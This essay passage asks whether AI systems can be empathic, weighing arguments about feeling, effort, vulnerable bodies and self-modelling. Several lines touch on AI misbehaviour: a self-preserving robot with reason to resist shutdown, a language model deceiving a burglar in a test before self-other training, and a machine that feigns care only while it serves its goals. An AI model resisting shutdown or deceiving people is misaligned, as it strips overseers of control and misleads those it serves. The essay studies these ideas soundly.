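It is reasonable for readers to sense someone behind the words. Macrine (2026) points out that until recently only living, vulnerable beings could hold a fluent conversation, so fluency was good evidence of a mind like ours. Macrine expects people to keep reacting to that signal even when they know they are talking to a machine. Because what is expressed can differ from what is felt, a low rating wouldn't show a lack of feeling either. For example, a shy man who lies awake worrying about his bereaved neighbour may still write her a dreadful letter.

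### Whether empathy requires feeling

In 2022 the philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argued that there are obstacles in principle to empathic AI in health care, which better engineering won't remove. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A good doctor does more than identify a patient's emotion correctly. The doctor's own emotional response draws attention to what matters to the patient.
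2. Patients who sense this response trust the doctor and say more about what is wrong.
3. AI systems don't have emotions, so they can have cognitive empathy at most.
4. An AI therefore can't replace a doctor where care depends on empathy.

Festor and colleagues think that their results support this argument, because GPT-4 had no advantage in shared feeling. But it seemed to share the reader's feelings about as much as ordinary people did, as one would expect if it is possible to express a feeling without having it.

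One reply is that the argument sets too high a standard. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* says that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and that AI can plausibly do both. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes defining empathy by what it does in a relationship. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, likewise considers how a machine's words make people feel. It notes that machines can express empathy without some human biases, such as caring more for people like oneself.

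This is partly an argument about what "empathy" means. If it includes affective empathy, a machine without feelings lacks some of it by definition. The first two steps are more interesting because they are claims about what a doctor's feelings do, which researchers could check. A doctor who catches some of a patient's fear may notice that the patient has avoided asking about the test results. A machine might learn from thousands of recorded consultations to notice the same thing. To compare them, researchers would have to measure what patients disclose, whether they take their medicine and how they are months later, rather than rely on a rating of one written reply.

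The argument better supports a rule that machines should be honest about feelings. A machine that writes "That sounds frightening" may be right, but "My heart aches for you" is probably false. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care, so little might be lost by leaving out claims of shared feeling when people know they are talking to a machine. Thornton draws a comparison with placebos, which can help people but still raise the question of whether using them is right.

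### Whether its value lies in its cost

The psychologist Anat Perry, a co-author of the experiments with labels, has a different objection. In a 2023 commentary she argued that we value human empathy partly because it takes effort. A friend who leaves work to sit with someone in hospital shows that the patient matters to her. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that her visit is also evidence about the future, because a friend who comes now will probably come again. A chatbot can comfort a million people at once without giving anything up, so the same words from it carry less information. In a May 2026 talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry reported experiments in which people's sense of how much human effort had gone into a response strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

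Wenger and colleagues' results support only part of this. The more effort participants saw in a reply, the more it made them feel heard, and this link tended to be stronger for human replies. But in all four experiments, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. They may have been judging by the length and detail of the replies, forgetting how little effort these take a machine.

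Perry's explanation of why a friend's comfort is special still seems right, but it isn't a reason to think that machines can't empathise, because it depends on what the comforter gives up and not on what they feel. A brother who turns up grudgingly and feels very little has still given up his evening, while a machine that truly felt for a million people at once would give up nothing for any of them. Not everyone who wants comfort wants proof of friendship, either. Someone awake with worry at two in the morning may just want to talk it through, and may be glad not to keep anyone else awake.

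### Whether it requires a vulnerable body

Damasio, who proposed that bodily feelings guide human decisions, has also helped to develop the most detailed case that machines need something like a living body in order to care. He and Kingson Man set out the first part in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including both of them, extended it to empathy in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). The combined argument runs roughly as follows:

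1. Living things must keep their temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits, or they die. Feelings tell an animal how well this is going.
2. An ordinary robot has nothing comparable at stake. Engineers could change that by building one from soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, and giving it the task of keeping itself in working order.
3. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, and the internal states that kept track of this would be its equivalent of feelings.
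4. The robot could use what it had learned about its own states to recognise similar states in others.
5. Its designers should connect the two, so that signs of harm to someone else disturb the robot much as harm to itself does.
6. As it became better at reasoning, it could extend this response to people it never meets and harms that are years away. Without the earlier steps, better reasoning would only make it a more capable sociopath.

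People born unable to feel pain let us test whether someone must be able to feel pain to care properly about another person's. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 such people, who recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else. But when they watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower and were less upset than other people were. Having felt pain therefore seems to help most when other signs are missing, but people can recognise it, and sympathise, without ever having felt it. These people still had bodies that could be injured, and had known fear and sadness, so the study doesn't show that a machine with no feelings could do the same.

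A vulnerable body isn't enough to make someone empathise, since psychopaths have one. Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders videos of hands being hurt or caressed, and the offenders' brains responded less than other people's did. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders seem to have had much of the ability to empathise, but didn't habitually use it.

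The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, and it isn't obvious that this step needs soft materials. A programmer could make any system's reward depend on how people seem to be doing. Being breakable might give the system a better idea of what harm is like, but it could learn a great deal about harm from people's descriptions.

Even if the connection works and the robot finds human suffering painful, it might not help. Batson's students could end their discomfort by leaving, and most of those who thought Elaine was unlike them did. The robot might likewise avoid hospitals or learn to ignore its own sensors. It would need concern for people as well as shared distress. A robot whose basic task is to keep itself in working order would also have an unusually direct reason to resist being switched off.

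### Modelling others as oneself

Sutskever has suggested that an AI might come to care about others by modelling them as it models itself. This doesn't depend on having a vulnerable body. He told Patel that he thought human empathy arose this way, because it is efficient to use one circuit to model both oneself and others. As evidence he mentioned mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. He also mentioned people's empathy for animals, which would make sense as a by-product of such a circuit.

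The placebo experiment fits this account of people, but a shared circuit doesn't necessarily lead to kindness. A chess engine typically evaluates its opponent's position with the same function as its own, since a second function would be redundant. It then chooses the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Something else has to determine whether another's gain counts for or against an action. In Byrnes's account of innate social drives, the friend-or-enemy factor does this.

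Using oneself as a model of others is also efficient only when they are similar. A person can guess how a neighbour's burn feels by remembering their own. An AI that had never been burnt, tired or afraid of dying would predict people badly by imagining itself in their place. Language models seem to have developed in the opposite order, learning to model human characters first. Claude now uses the same emotion-like patterns for its own replies as for its users and for people in stories. These patterns are a kind of shared circuit, although Claude also uses them for the stories' villains.

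In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues trained language models to process statements about themselves and matching statements about others in more similar ways, to test whether this would change the models' behaviour. In the test, a burglar wanted to know which room to try, and the model could direct him to a valuable object or a cheap one. A small model called Mistral 7B misled the burglar about 74% of the time before the training and about 17% afterwards. The model had become more honest, at least in this game, but telling a burglar where to find valuables is little evidence of concern for their owner.

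### Whether anyone should build such machines

If empathy requires feeling, building an empathic machine means building something that can suffer. Dietrich and colleagues think this makes most of the usual reasons for creating a human-like psychology unacceptable. They compare doing it for the challenge with having a baby, or getting a dog, out of boredom. Doing it to get dangerous or unpleasant work done would be no better, because a worker with a human-like mind is a slave if people own it and can switch it off.

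Yet Dietrich and colleagues also want AIs that can work alongside people, which they say requires cognitive empathy and a capacity to care about others' goals. If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right that caring requires vulnerability, it will be hard to build such an AI that doesn't also suffer. The conflict disappears if a machine can feel concern without distress, and there is some evidence that people can at least partly separate the two. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues found in 2014 that training volunteers to share the feelings of people in upsetting videos made the volunteers feel worse, and that later training in compassion made them feel better. This suggests that engineers needn't reproduce human distress to build a machine that wants to help. But compassion is still a feeling, so the study doesn't show that a machine without feelings could be concerned about anyone.

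Others think the greater danger is a capable machine with no fellow feeling. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that a reliable sense of right and wrong depends on a nervous system that can feel pain and love. A machine without one might act lovingly while that served its goals, then stop as soon as its calculations changed. Stewart compares it to a psychopath who imitates empathy. Unlike Christov-Moore and colleagues, Stewart doesn't think engineers can solve the problem by building feeling into machines, because a nervous system has to grow. The paper concludes that people should stay in charge.

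The comparison with psychopaths is a fair warning against trusting a machine because it sounds kind. But psychopaths still have human motives, such as wanting money, excitement or power over others, and a machine without fellow feeling may have none of these. Lacking fellow feeling does not by itself make a machine dangerous, since a spreadsheet lacks it too. A machine is dangerous when it is very capable, has a goal that conflicts with people's welfare, and has nothing to restrain it. Fellow feeling might restrain such a machine, but so might a firm rule or people who can switch it off. Feeling can also do harm, as when a parent cheats other people's children to benefit their own.

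The vulnerable robot also poses an ethical problem, which gets worse the better the robot works. If its inner states only record damage, the robot doesn't suffer when it tears, but its empathy may be as much a performance as a chatbot's. If it feels those states, then to make people safer its designers have created something that suffers, and a factory could make thousands of them.

Making machines less like people wouldn't entirely remove the moral problem. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that future AI persons might deserve the same rights as people while living very differently. Some might split into several individuals and merge again at will, which would make it hard to say how many had rights. A machine that didn't cry out or fear death might still have experiences that mattered to it, and someone checking only for human kinds of suffering could easily miss them.
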